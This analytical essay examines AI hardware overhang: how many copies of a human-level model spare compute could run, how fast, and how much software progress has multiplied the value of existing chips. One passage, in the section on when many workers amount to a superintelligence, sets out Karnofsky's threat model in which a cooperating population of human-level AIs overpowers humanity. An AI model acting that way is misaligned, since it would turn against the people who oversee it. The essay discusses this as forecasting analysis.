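In the most extreme software-limited case, a single idea is missing. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) discusses this case as one of three possible routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is at least human-level in every cognitive domain. On the other two routes, the field has reached or will reach a "runway", a stage at which researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and a government could build AGI within several years by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. As a share of the US economy, that spending would be equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

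With no runway, AI keeps improving at roughly its current pace and nobody has a clear plan for reaching AGI. Large overhangs of hardware and software engineering build up in the meantime. Then someone makes a discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, that takes almost no resources to apply and quickly turns existing technology into AGI. In the formula, *T* could be decades, but nobody would know its value until the wait was over.

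Levin and Maas would find this surprising. They observe that the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics experiments all succeeded through large-scale engineering, and they see no particular reason why AGI should be different. This is weak evidence, because they chose their precedents from among giant engineering projects, which excludes breakthroughs that needed only one clever person and a blackboard.

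Levin and Maas's argument from funding is better. In 2020 no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they took as a sign that nobody knew how to turn that much money into AGI. They wrote that a sudden large increase would probably mean that a lab had found productive ways to spend it. Investment in AI has since grown enormously. Investors can be wrong, but by this measure the field now looks more like it is on a runway than waiting for a single discovery.

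### Is faster hardware progress desirable?

If cheap hardware makes a late breakthrough more dangerous, slower hardware progress might be safer. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that faster hardware progress is probably bad on balance from an "impersonal" perspective, which also counts the lives of people who don't exist yet. AI would arrive sooner, and its developers could rely on brute force, so they would need to understand less about how it works. A larger overhang would also make the take-off faster.

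Bostrom sees one advantage in a faster take-off, a higher chance that one decision-making body ends up in charge of the world instead of several competing ones. But people would have less time to respond, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Cheap hardware would also give small projects a better chance of success, and he expects them to care less about safety.

A modest change in the pace of hardware progress can greatly change the surplus. Suppose compute per dollar has to double ten times before a lab can afford to run human-level AI, and the software will take 35 years. At 2.5 years per doubling, the hardware is ready after 25 years, and the remaining ten years create a 16-fold surplus. If each doubling takes two years instead, the hardware is ready after 20 years, and the remaining 15 years create a surplus of about 180-fold.

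However, this calculation assumes that software arrives on the same date either way, which conflicts with Bostrom's point about brute force. If cheap computers let programmers succeed with cruder methods, they will finish sooner. They would also have more compute for experiments, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses experimental compute as a possible limit on software research. If faster hardware brought the software forward by seven years, the surplus in this example would be 16-fold again. If crude methods also needed more compute per copy, as they might, the surplus would be even smaller. Faster hardware progress therefore makes early arrival more likely, but it could make the overhang larger or smaller.

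Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we decide. This view favors speed, because many people alive today will die within the century unless advanced technology saves them. He doubts that society needs much better computers for other purposes, such as communication. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections Grace reports, replies that people in the 1800s could just as easily have thought they had enough machines.

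Sandberg briefly suggested slowing Moore's law to guard against a late breakthrough with a large overhang, but he doubted that anyone would want to. He wrote that most people would not see such a breakthrough coming, so they would have little reason to protect against it.

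## What could spare compute do for a human-level system?

Someone with human-level software and spare chips can run more copies of the software, run each copy faster, or let each copy do more computation before it answers. These uses compete for the same chips. Running more copies gives the most predictable gain, and most published estimates count only the extra copies.

### More copies

A cluster that trains a large model can then run a great many copies of it, as with Llama 3, mainly because training processes so much text. Training also takes more computation per token, about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A finished model needs only the two that produce a prediction, since the other four are for working out how to correct it.

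Suppose a lab trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the lab manages to use 40% of that capacity:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The model has a trillion parameters, so it needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token it generates. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, so suppose the lab now uses only 10% of their capacity:

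100,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 5 million tokens per second

At ten tokens per second each, that is 500,000 copies, on machines the lab already has.

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that compares such estimates, cites the researcher Tom Davidson's calculation that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it. He expected this number to rise to 3 million for the next model, with ten times as many parameters, and 30 million for the one after that, because training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run each copy as models get larger.

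Holden Karnofsky reached a much higher number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. Working from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, so the compute used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. But his training run is almost 3,000 times as large as the one in the example above. With the smaller run, the same division gives only about 110,000 copies for a year. If human-level AI takes much less compute to train than he assumed, the surplus left after training will also be much smaller.

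All these counts depend on how many tokens make up a person's work. *Counting AGIs* lists several benchmarks, from typing speed (about 1.2 tokens per second) to Davidson's deliberately generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks (about 13). Depending on the benchmark, the example's 5 million tokens per second would equal the work of 375,000 to 4.3 million people.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares two ways of converting tokens into workers. It estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first method uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. The second method uses software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed. GPT-5 typically needed between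 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The paper's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The second method is the better guide because it is based on finished work. It gives 54,000 to 540,000 workers for the example cluster, compared with 1.8 million when estimated from thinking speed. However, METR's tasks all involve software, and the method covers only work that the AI can already do.

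Part of the count comes from longer hours. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) can run all 168 hours of the week, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts one as about 4.2 full-time employees. Li and Bye also show that the count depends heavily on the model, since the same future hardware could run at least 11 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, as on the most capable models.

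Memory also limits the number of copies. Copies can share one set of parameters, but each needs separate space for what it has read and written, and agents on long tasks accumulate a lot of this. Chips that do arithmetic at similar speeds can therefore support very different numbers of agents. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Real systems may fall short of the calculated capacity. In a check with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the predicted throughput, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

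### The brain as a yardstick

Current models are a poor basis for counting human-level workers because they aren't human-level in every respect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Another approach starts from the human brain, the only human-level system that exists. Bostrom's 1998 paper estimated the computing power needed to match it at between about 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The low figure comes from Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that do similar image processing and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The high figure assumes that the computer simulates every neuron individually.

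Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed four estimation methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP per second is needed.

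The table applies these figures to the example cluster, again at 10% use.

| Compute to run one human-level system | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second (the language model in the example) | 500,000 |
| 10^14 (Bostrom's low estimate) | 100,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10,000 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's high estimate) | 100 |
| 10^21 (very unlikely, according to Carlsmith) | None at human speed |

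In the last row, the whole cluster could run a single copy at 1% of human speed. Epoch AI's researchers did the same check on OpenAI's 2025 hardware and got about 100,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP per second. (They call this 500 times smaller than their estimate of 7 million, but it is about 70 times smaller.)

The brain figures describe how much compute would be enough for software as efficient as the brain. The first working program might be much less efficient, or more efficient because it doesn't have to imitate neurons. A commenter under *Counting AGIs* prefers 10^14, but doesn't expect human-level AI to be a language model. If human-level AI does develop from language models, counting tokens is probably more informative, because developers can measure how many their systems need for a given job.

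### Faster copies

In practice, running one copy 100 times as fast takes more compute than running 100 copies at ordinary speed. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so different chips can't simply write different parts of the same answer simultaneously.

For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip could do almost 600 operations in the time it takes to read one parameter, but a single copy of the model needs only two. The chip therefore has to serve about 300 copies with each reading to keep its arithmetic units busy, and it can run the first few hundred copies in little more time than it takes to run one.

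A lab can make a single copy faster by dividing the model among more chips, so that each has less to read. Suppose it divides a trillion parameters among 100 H100s. Reading them takes about 3 milliseconds per token, and exchanging intermediate results between chips might add another 2 milliseconds, so the copy produces about 200 tokens per second. With 1,000 chips, the reading time falls to 0.3 milliseconds, but if the exchanges still take 2 milliseconds, the copy produces only about 435 tokens per second, roughly double the speed with ten times the hardware. As long as the exchanges take that long, adding chips can't get the copy past 500 tokens per second.

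Better chips and networks would raise this limit. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark of how many coding agents a hardware system can serve at a required speed. NVIDIA reports results at 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent, about 2.4 and 7 times the rate of human thought that Epoch AI used. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. This depends on specialized chips and large gains in software efficiency, so spare hardware accounts for only part of this capacity.

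Fast thinkers also have to wait for slow processes. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose engineers take 100 days to develop a product, spending 80 days thinking and writing and 20 waiting for test results and deliveries. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast needs 1.6 days for its own work but still waits 20. It finishes in 21.6 days, 4.6 times as fast as the engineers. At a thousand times human speed, it would still take just over 20 days.

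Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects labs to run millions of copies of an AI system at 10 to 100 times human speed. But he adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world and outside software may respond too slowly to keep up with them. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Grace cites in *Superintelligence 6*, doubts that faster thought would speed up progress much.

What spare compute could do depends on the field. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development. If thinking makes up 99% of a mathematician's work, a 50-fold increase in thinking speed makes the whole job 34 times as fast. If thinking makes up half of a drug developer's work, the same increase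 makes the job just under twice as fast. Kelly's objection is therefore strong for medicine and weak for mathematics. An AI could also reorganize a project to reduce waiting, for instance by running tests in parallel.

### Better answers

Bostrom was less sure that extra compute would improve the quality of a system's thinking. Developers have since found two fairly dependable ways to use compute for this. They can let a model reason longer before it answers, or have it make many attempts and choose among them.

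Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent. With 22 attempts, it has a 90% chance of at least one success, and with 44 attempts, a 99% chance. But someone has to recognize the correct answer. Software can often test code and can check a formal proof, but a company can't try 44 business plans to see which one works. In practice, the attempts aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

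The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a typical gain from extra compute in its 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning models. An early version, R1-Zero, scored 71% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. When the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, the score rose to 86.7%. This used 64 times the compute and cut errors by slightly more than half.

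Board games offer a more optimistic case. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs of many sizes to play the simple board game Hex and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. If this trade also works in reverse over a wide range, a lab that runs a model with a thousand times the usual inference compute would get the benefit of about 350 times the training compute. That would be a big improvement, since GPT-4 took only about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

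The range is probably narrower for language models. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, who expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one of inference compute. Adding inference compute beyond that would help little. So a lab that relied on one technique would do better to use much of a thousandfold surplus to run extra copies than to improve quality. Epoch AI also notes that people can do many things that current models can't do with any amount of inference compute.

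Extra reasoning may reduce the overhang by using up spare compute. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that a model able to use hundreds of thousands of tokens productively would be doing the equivalent of a week's work. By METR's measure, GPT-5 needed about that many tokens for one hour's work. A Stanford study described by Quartz (2026) found that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary coding chats.

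If a system needs a thousand times as many reasoning tokens to match a person, the number of copies in the example falls from 500,000 to 500. Davidson expects something like this at first, because developers may reach human-level performance early by using a huge amount of compute for every copy. The AI workforce would then initially be smaller than the human one.

A lab could instead use its chips to train a smarter model. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a smaller number of smarter AIs would often achieve far more than a larger number of less smart ones, and point out that the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. They also cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. Voting is a clumsy way to combine ideas, so Kasparov's win may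 owe as much to the team's poor coordination as to his talent. But a large training run typically takes around 100 days, so this kind of improvement comes too late for a take-off that lasts days.

### How quickly could a lab switch over?

A lab could put a new model on its own machines quickly. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is a terabyte in size, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The servers already have power and cooling, and engineers already know how to replace an old model with a new one.

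However, a lab would gain only modest extra capacity by stopping other work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute in 2025 to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If it had stopped all training and experiments, it could have run about 2.3 times as many copies. The chips that already ran models served paying customers, whom a lab would have to turn away to make room for other work.

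For a larger increase, the lab needs other people's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own almost all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

The commenter under *Counting AGIs* argues that this hardly matters, since a company with human-level AI could earn so much from each chip that it would outbid every other customer. The post gives two reasons for doubt. Rival AI companies would compete for the same chips, and a government project might refuse to run its software on outside machines for security reasons. The company with human-level AI would probably still get the chips, but existing customers have contracts and some of the biggest cloud companies develop AI themselves, so the deals are unlikely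 to take only days.

Some of those chips would be more useful than others. In the AgentPerf results, one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, while one H200, from an earlier generation, ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The size of the gap depends partly on the model and speeds the testers chose. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that different kinds of agents need very different amounts of memory for the same amount of arithmetic, so no single type of chip suits them all.

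The usefulness of spare compute also depends on the network connecting it. A terabyte of parameters would fill the memory of 13 H100s, not counting working space, and those chips would need very fast links between them. Millions of home computers might have plenty of processing power in total, but they would run such a model extremely slowly over ordinary internet connections.

Within days, a lab could fill its own servers and any it can rent with copies of the model. Taking over a large share of the world's AI chips would more likely take months. If thieves published the model's parameters, other chip owners could run it without any deals, but they would use the copies for their own purposes. Building new data centers takes longer still. Epoch AI assumes in one projection that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the wait.

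### When do many workers amount to a superintelligence?

The example's 500,000 workers equal about 0.01% of the world's working-age population, but 50 times the staff of the leading AI labs, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10,000. Surplus compute could therefore let AI do most of the labor in one small field long before it rivaled humanity as a whole.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could overpower people without being individually smarter than them. In his view, a cooperating population of human-level AIs about as large as humanity would be enough. Such a population could win a conflict with humanity without being much better at science or engineering, and so without meeting the higher standard of strong superintelligence.

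More workers help only if they have different useful things to do. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory can double output by making the same goods as the first, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. The serial bottlenecks that Shulman and Sandberg described would also remain. In Trammell's example, a robot factory can't double its productivity within ten minutes, however many engineers it hires.

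Copies of one model have advantages over a human team of the same size. They start with the same knowledge, don't need years of education, and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-off increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. There would still be a limit, because each copy would have to rely on summaries of the others' work. If 500,000 copies each wrote a 1,000-token report every day, they would produce 500 million tokens a day. Copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

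Forethought describes an economic model that puts numbers on this kind of limit for AI research, where progress requires both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two inputs count equally and the compute stays fixed, the formula is:

pace of progress = (0.5 × *L*^(−0.2) + 0.5)^(−5)

*L* is the number of researchers relative to today, and a pace of 1 is today's pace. Progress is 2.8 times as fast with ten times as many researchers, about 10 times as fast with a thousand times as many, and about 24 times as fast with a million times as many. The pace can't exceed 32 however many researchers there are, which is close to the 30-fold limit that Forethought gives. This limit is very sensitive to the exponent of −0.2, which is an assumption. With an exponent of −0.4, the limit would be below six.

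The model also overstates the gain from extra researchers if they come from a hardware overhang. They run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so adding copies reduces the compute available for experiments, which the model holds fixed.

These limits matter least for work that divides into separate, easily checked pieces. A million copies could search a million programs for security flaws at the same time, but they couldn't find out within a week whether a drug is safe to take for a year.

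## How much more can old hardware do with new software?

Better software raises the overhang ratio, because the same machine can then do more. Running a new program on an old computer is one way to measure this gain. If a program from 2019 works well on a computer from 1999, the old hardware was already good enough and only the software was missing. Running an old program on a new computer instead measures the gain from faster hardware alone.

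### Chess

Chess suits this test because Elo ratings put players from different periods on one scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Such programs search through possible sequences of moves, so Hippke could imitate a slower computer by limiting how many positions Stockfish examined. In 10,000 simulated games, Stockfish played slowed-down copies of itself and several older programs, which gave a rating for each speed. Hippke then used old speed tests to work out which year's computers ran at each speed.

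| Computer | Approximate rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| Desktop, around 2020 | 3,400 |
| Desktop, 1997 (300 MHz Pentium II) | 3,000 |
| Desktop, 1994 (100 MHz 486) | 2,850 |

The bottom figure is the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer in 1997. With better software, an ordinary desktop could have matched him three years earlier. Hippke estimates that the programs of the time needed a computer slightly more than ten years newer, with two to three orders of magnitude more compute, to play as well as Stockfish did on the old one.

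The gap narrows on even older machines, because a very slow computer can't do much whatever method it uses. Hippke guesses that future chess programs won't widen the gap beyond three orders of magnitude.

Neural networks did less well on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s processor. Larger networks might not run on such machines at all. This result is more relevant to AI than Stockfish's because today's leading AI systems are neural networks. As Hippke notes, if human-level AI needs special chips or a lot of memory, the world's older computers add little to the overhang.

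Readers questioned the size of the gap. One asked whether a rating of 2,800 meant the same in the 1990s as it does today. Hippke replied that top ratings had risen because more very good players had entered the field, not because the scale had drifted. Another reader pointed out that Houdini 3, a strong program from 2013, responded quite differently to being slowed down, and Hippke agreed that the result depends on the program. Choosing a different program could therefore change the estimate considerably, but probably wouldn't eliminate the gap.

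The program used in the test would also have been very hard to develop on the old computer. Stockfish's developers check new versions by playing them against earlier ones, which would have taken hundreds of times as long on the machines of 1994. Programmers then lacked the computing power for this testing, as well as some of the ideas behind the program.

Hippke tried the opposite comparison in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, an old version of a program that was among the best from 1980 to 2005, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish on the same modern computer. Hippke couldn't tell from a total defeat how much more compute Rebel would have needed to match Stockfish, so Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish instead. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same period,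 desktop processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Software progress over those eight years was therefore equivalent to five doublings of compute, compared with three from better hardware. All these games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumes that the result also holds for slower ones.

### Logic problems

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new SAT solvers on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 server. SAT, the Boolean satisfiability problem, is the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on 200 problems each, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

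| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer slightly beat old software on the new one. But if we count every problem that at least one solver in each group finished, the two groups tie at 124. Unlike the chess results, these scores don't translate into a factor of compute, because some problems are far harder than others.

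Hardware and software progress also reinforced each other. On average, the newer computer let the old solvers finish 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, did best of all the solvers on the new computer but worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Programmers write for the machines they have, so testing new software on an old computer can understate what software written for that computer could do.

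Fichte and colleagues also tested a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who programmed several generations of methods in the same plain style, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of one idea. On the 2019 computer, a basic search that backs up whenever it reaches a dead end solved 4 of the 200 problems, while a search that also learns a new rule from each dead end solved 98. The learning search still solved 31 on the 1999 computer, far more than the basic search solved on hardware twenty years newer.

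However, that result depends on what else the solver does. With an extra program that simplifies each problem first, the basic search solved 45 problems on the new computer, while the learning version still solved only 31 on the old one. Developers also built the learning method gradually from several techniques, some already in the 1996 solver Grasp and others from around 2001.

### Do algorithms improve in steps or jumps?

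*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is the most useful early survey. It covers Boolean satisfiability (SAT), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, and that improvement was usually incremental and fairly smooth. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of that from hardware. Go programs improved by about one stone a year (a stone is the standard unit of handicap).

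Grace warns that people tend to report on algorithms that improved unusually fast. In SAT competitions, where the organizers set the problems in advance, performance rose by 5 to 15% a year. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. At 5 to 15% a year, twenty years of better software would multiply performance by about 3 to 16, far less than the factor of hundreds that Hippke found in chess over a shorter period.

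Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found much less smooth progress. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for solving one problem exactly. About half the families had improved little or not at all. But 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a new method made a practically impossible calculation manageable. One problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. For a list of a million numbers, a single improved algorithm was a million times faster than brute force.

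These gains were "large, but infrequent". A family had only 1.44 improvements on average after its first algorithm. The gains also depended on the size of the problem. Only 18% of families had improved faster than hardware for problems with a thousand items, compared with 43% for problems with a billion.

This is good evidence that one discovery can suddenly make an existing computer vastly more useful, but weaker evidence that human-level AI would arrive this way. Sherry and Thompson count an improvement only if it changes how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, which excludes most small improvements. The first algorithm in a family is also often brute force, which is easy to beat by a huge factor. Grace mostly looked at the performance of complete programs, which combine many algorithms and handle many kinds of problem, so a large gain in one part may do little for the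 whole. AI systems are more like these programs, since they also combine many parts and don't solve one exactly defined problem.

### Language models

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a slightly better model on eight H100 chips in three hours, for about $73. He calculated that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold per year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

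Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell roughly tenfold from 2019 to 2024. If that price has changed little since, better software accounts for the remaining factor of about 60. OpenAI could then have trained GPT-2 on its 2019 chips for around $700, provided today's methods work as well on them. According to the post, its cost comparison could easily be off by a factor of four.

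*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates software progress in larger models by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The researchers used three families of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods and data, to measure how much capability rises with training compute alone. They attributed any further improvement among leading models to better software. They estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold per year.

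Estimates of yearly software progress are very uncertain. One Llama family implies fourfold progress a year and another twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. In a wider review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. But he finds it odd that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

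Better training data is part of the explanation. Patel and Han (2026) ran something close to the SAT experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with methods from each year between 2019 and 2025, on public text collections from each of those years. Switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest methods to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes helped as much as using about 15 times the compute, which is a 1.57-fold gain per year. They used easy multiple-choice tests, and another kind of test could favor different data.

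Some software gains also rely on compute that someone else has already used. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a larger language model, with 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT had to learn from BERT, so a lab with only old computers couldn't have made it first. Once a larger lab had trained BERT, the old computers might have been able to run DistilBERT.

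### Gains that need large machines

Another possible reason for the high estimates is that some methods help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including other researchers' estimates for untested improvements still gave a total of less than a factor of 100.

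Comparing designs at several sizes revealed a much larger effect. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind most current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew with the level of performance required. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level, and a 29th as much to reach a more demanding one.

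In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the largest job in the table. The middle row is an interpolation from the same research.

| Compute used to train the model | Gain from better algorithms, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | About 20-fold |
| 10^18 FLOP | About 155-fold |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 3,360-fold |

For training models on old or small machines, better software therefore helps much less than the headline figures suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from software is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of Moore's law. A single H100 can do a hundred times 10^16 FLOP in under an hour.

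The bottom row is much less certain than the other two. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. Both findings could be correct, because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested changes in model design and training, not different datasets. The 8,000-fold figure covers everything that made one developer's model more efficient than another's, which could include better data.

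Small machines might also have gained little because few researchers were looking for methods that suited them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large models because their budgets were growing. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have looked for other methods.

The same paper gives an extreme example of progress that depends on scale:

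capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute, both in arbitrary units. If *A* is 1,000 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from them. But increasing *T* to 1,000 raises capability to a million, a 10,000-fold gain from 100 times the compute.

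This makes old computers less useful but makes a large surplus of modern hardware more useful. A lab that suddenly got far more compute could benefit from methods that had seemed unimpressive at a smaller scale, though it would first have to train a new model.

These figures all concern training, but the overhang ratio depends on running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of how much better software has reduced those costs, based on the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the estimated reduction is a factor of about 3.2 per year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). At that rate, the same servers could run about 33 times as many copies of an equally capable model after three years.

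Much older machines wouldn't benefit in the same way. The 1999 computer in the SAT test had 1.5 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold even a two-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

### A gap seen in hindsight

One reader of Hippke's first post concluded that progress in algorithms inherently implies a hardware overhang, in this case equivalent to more than ten years of Moore's law. This is true in that the old computers could have run the better program. But the overhang can cause a sudden jump only if the better program also arrives suddenly.

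The table shows two invented histories of a program. In both, a computer from year 0 can run one copy of the program at first and 32 copies with the software from year 5.

| Copies that the year 0 computer can run | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One discovery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

Running the final program on the original computer will show a 32-fold gap in both cases, even though only the bottom row contains a sudden release. Researchers have to look at the versions in between to tell the two cases apart.

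Where new AI software has got much more out of the same hardware, it has mostly done so in small steps. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. By May 2025, contestants had set 21 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 3. That is a 15-fold gain on the same hardware, but the average record was only about 14% better than the one before. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that most records in the contest for a somewhat larger model were also modest improvements. The 32-fold gap between the two versions of Stockfish likewise built up over ten major releases, one of which introduced a neural network for judging positions.

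The transformer is the best counterexample. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they could account for, measured in orders of magnitude, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They describe progress as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design. They estimate that the switch gave about a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels. This probably overstates the jump developers saw at the time, because the comparison uses a basic LSTM of a kind available in 2012 rather than a later variant. The advantage then grew over several years as developers trained larger models, which shows that even a single discovery can take effect gradually if its full benefit depends on machines nobody has built yet.

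The transformer's gain was also mainly in training. A similar discovery just before human-level AI might let a lab train a much better model, but it wouldn't immediately let the lab run more copies of a model it already had.

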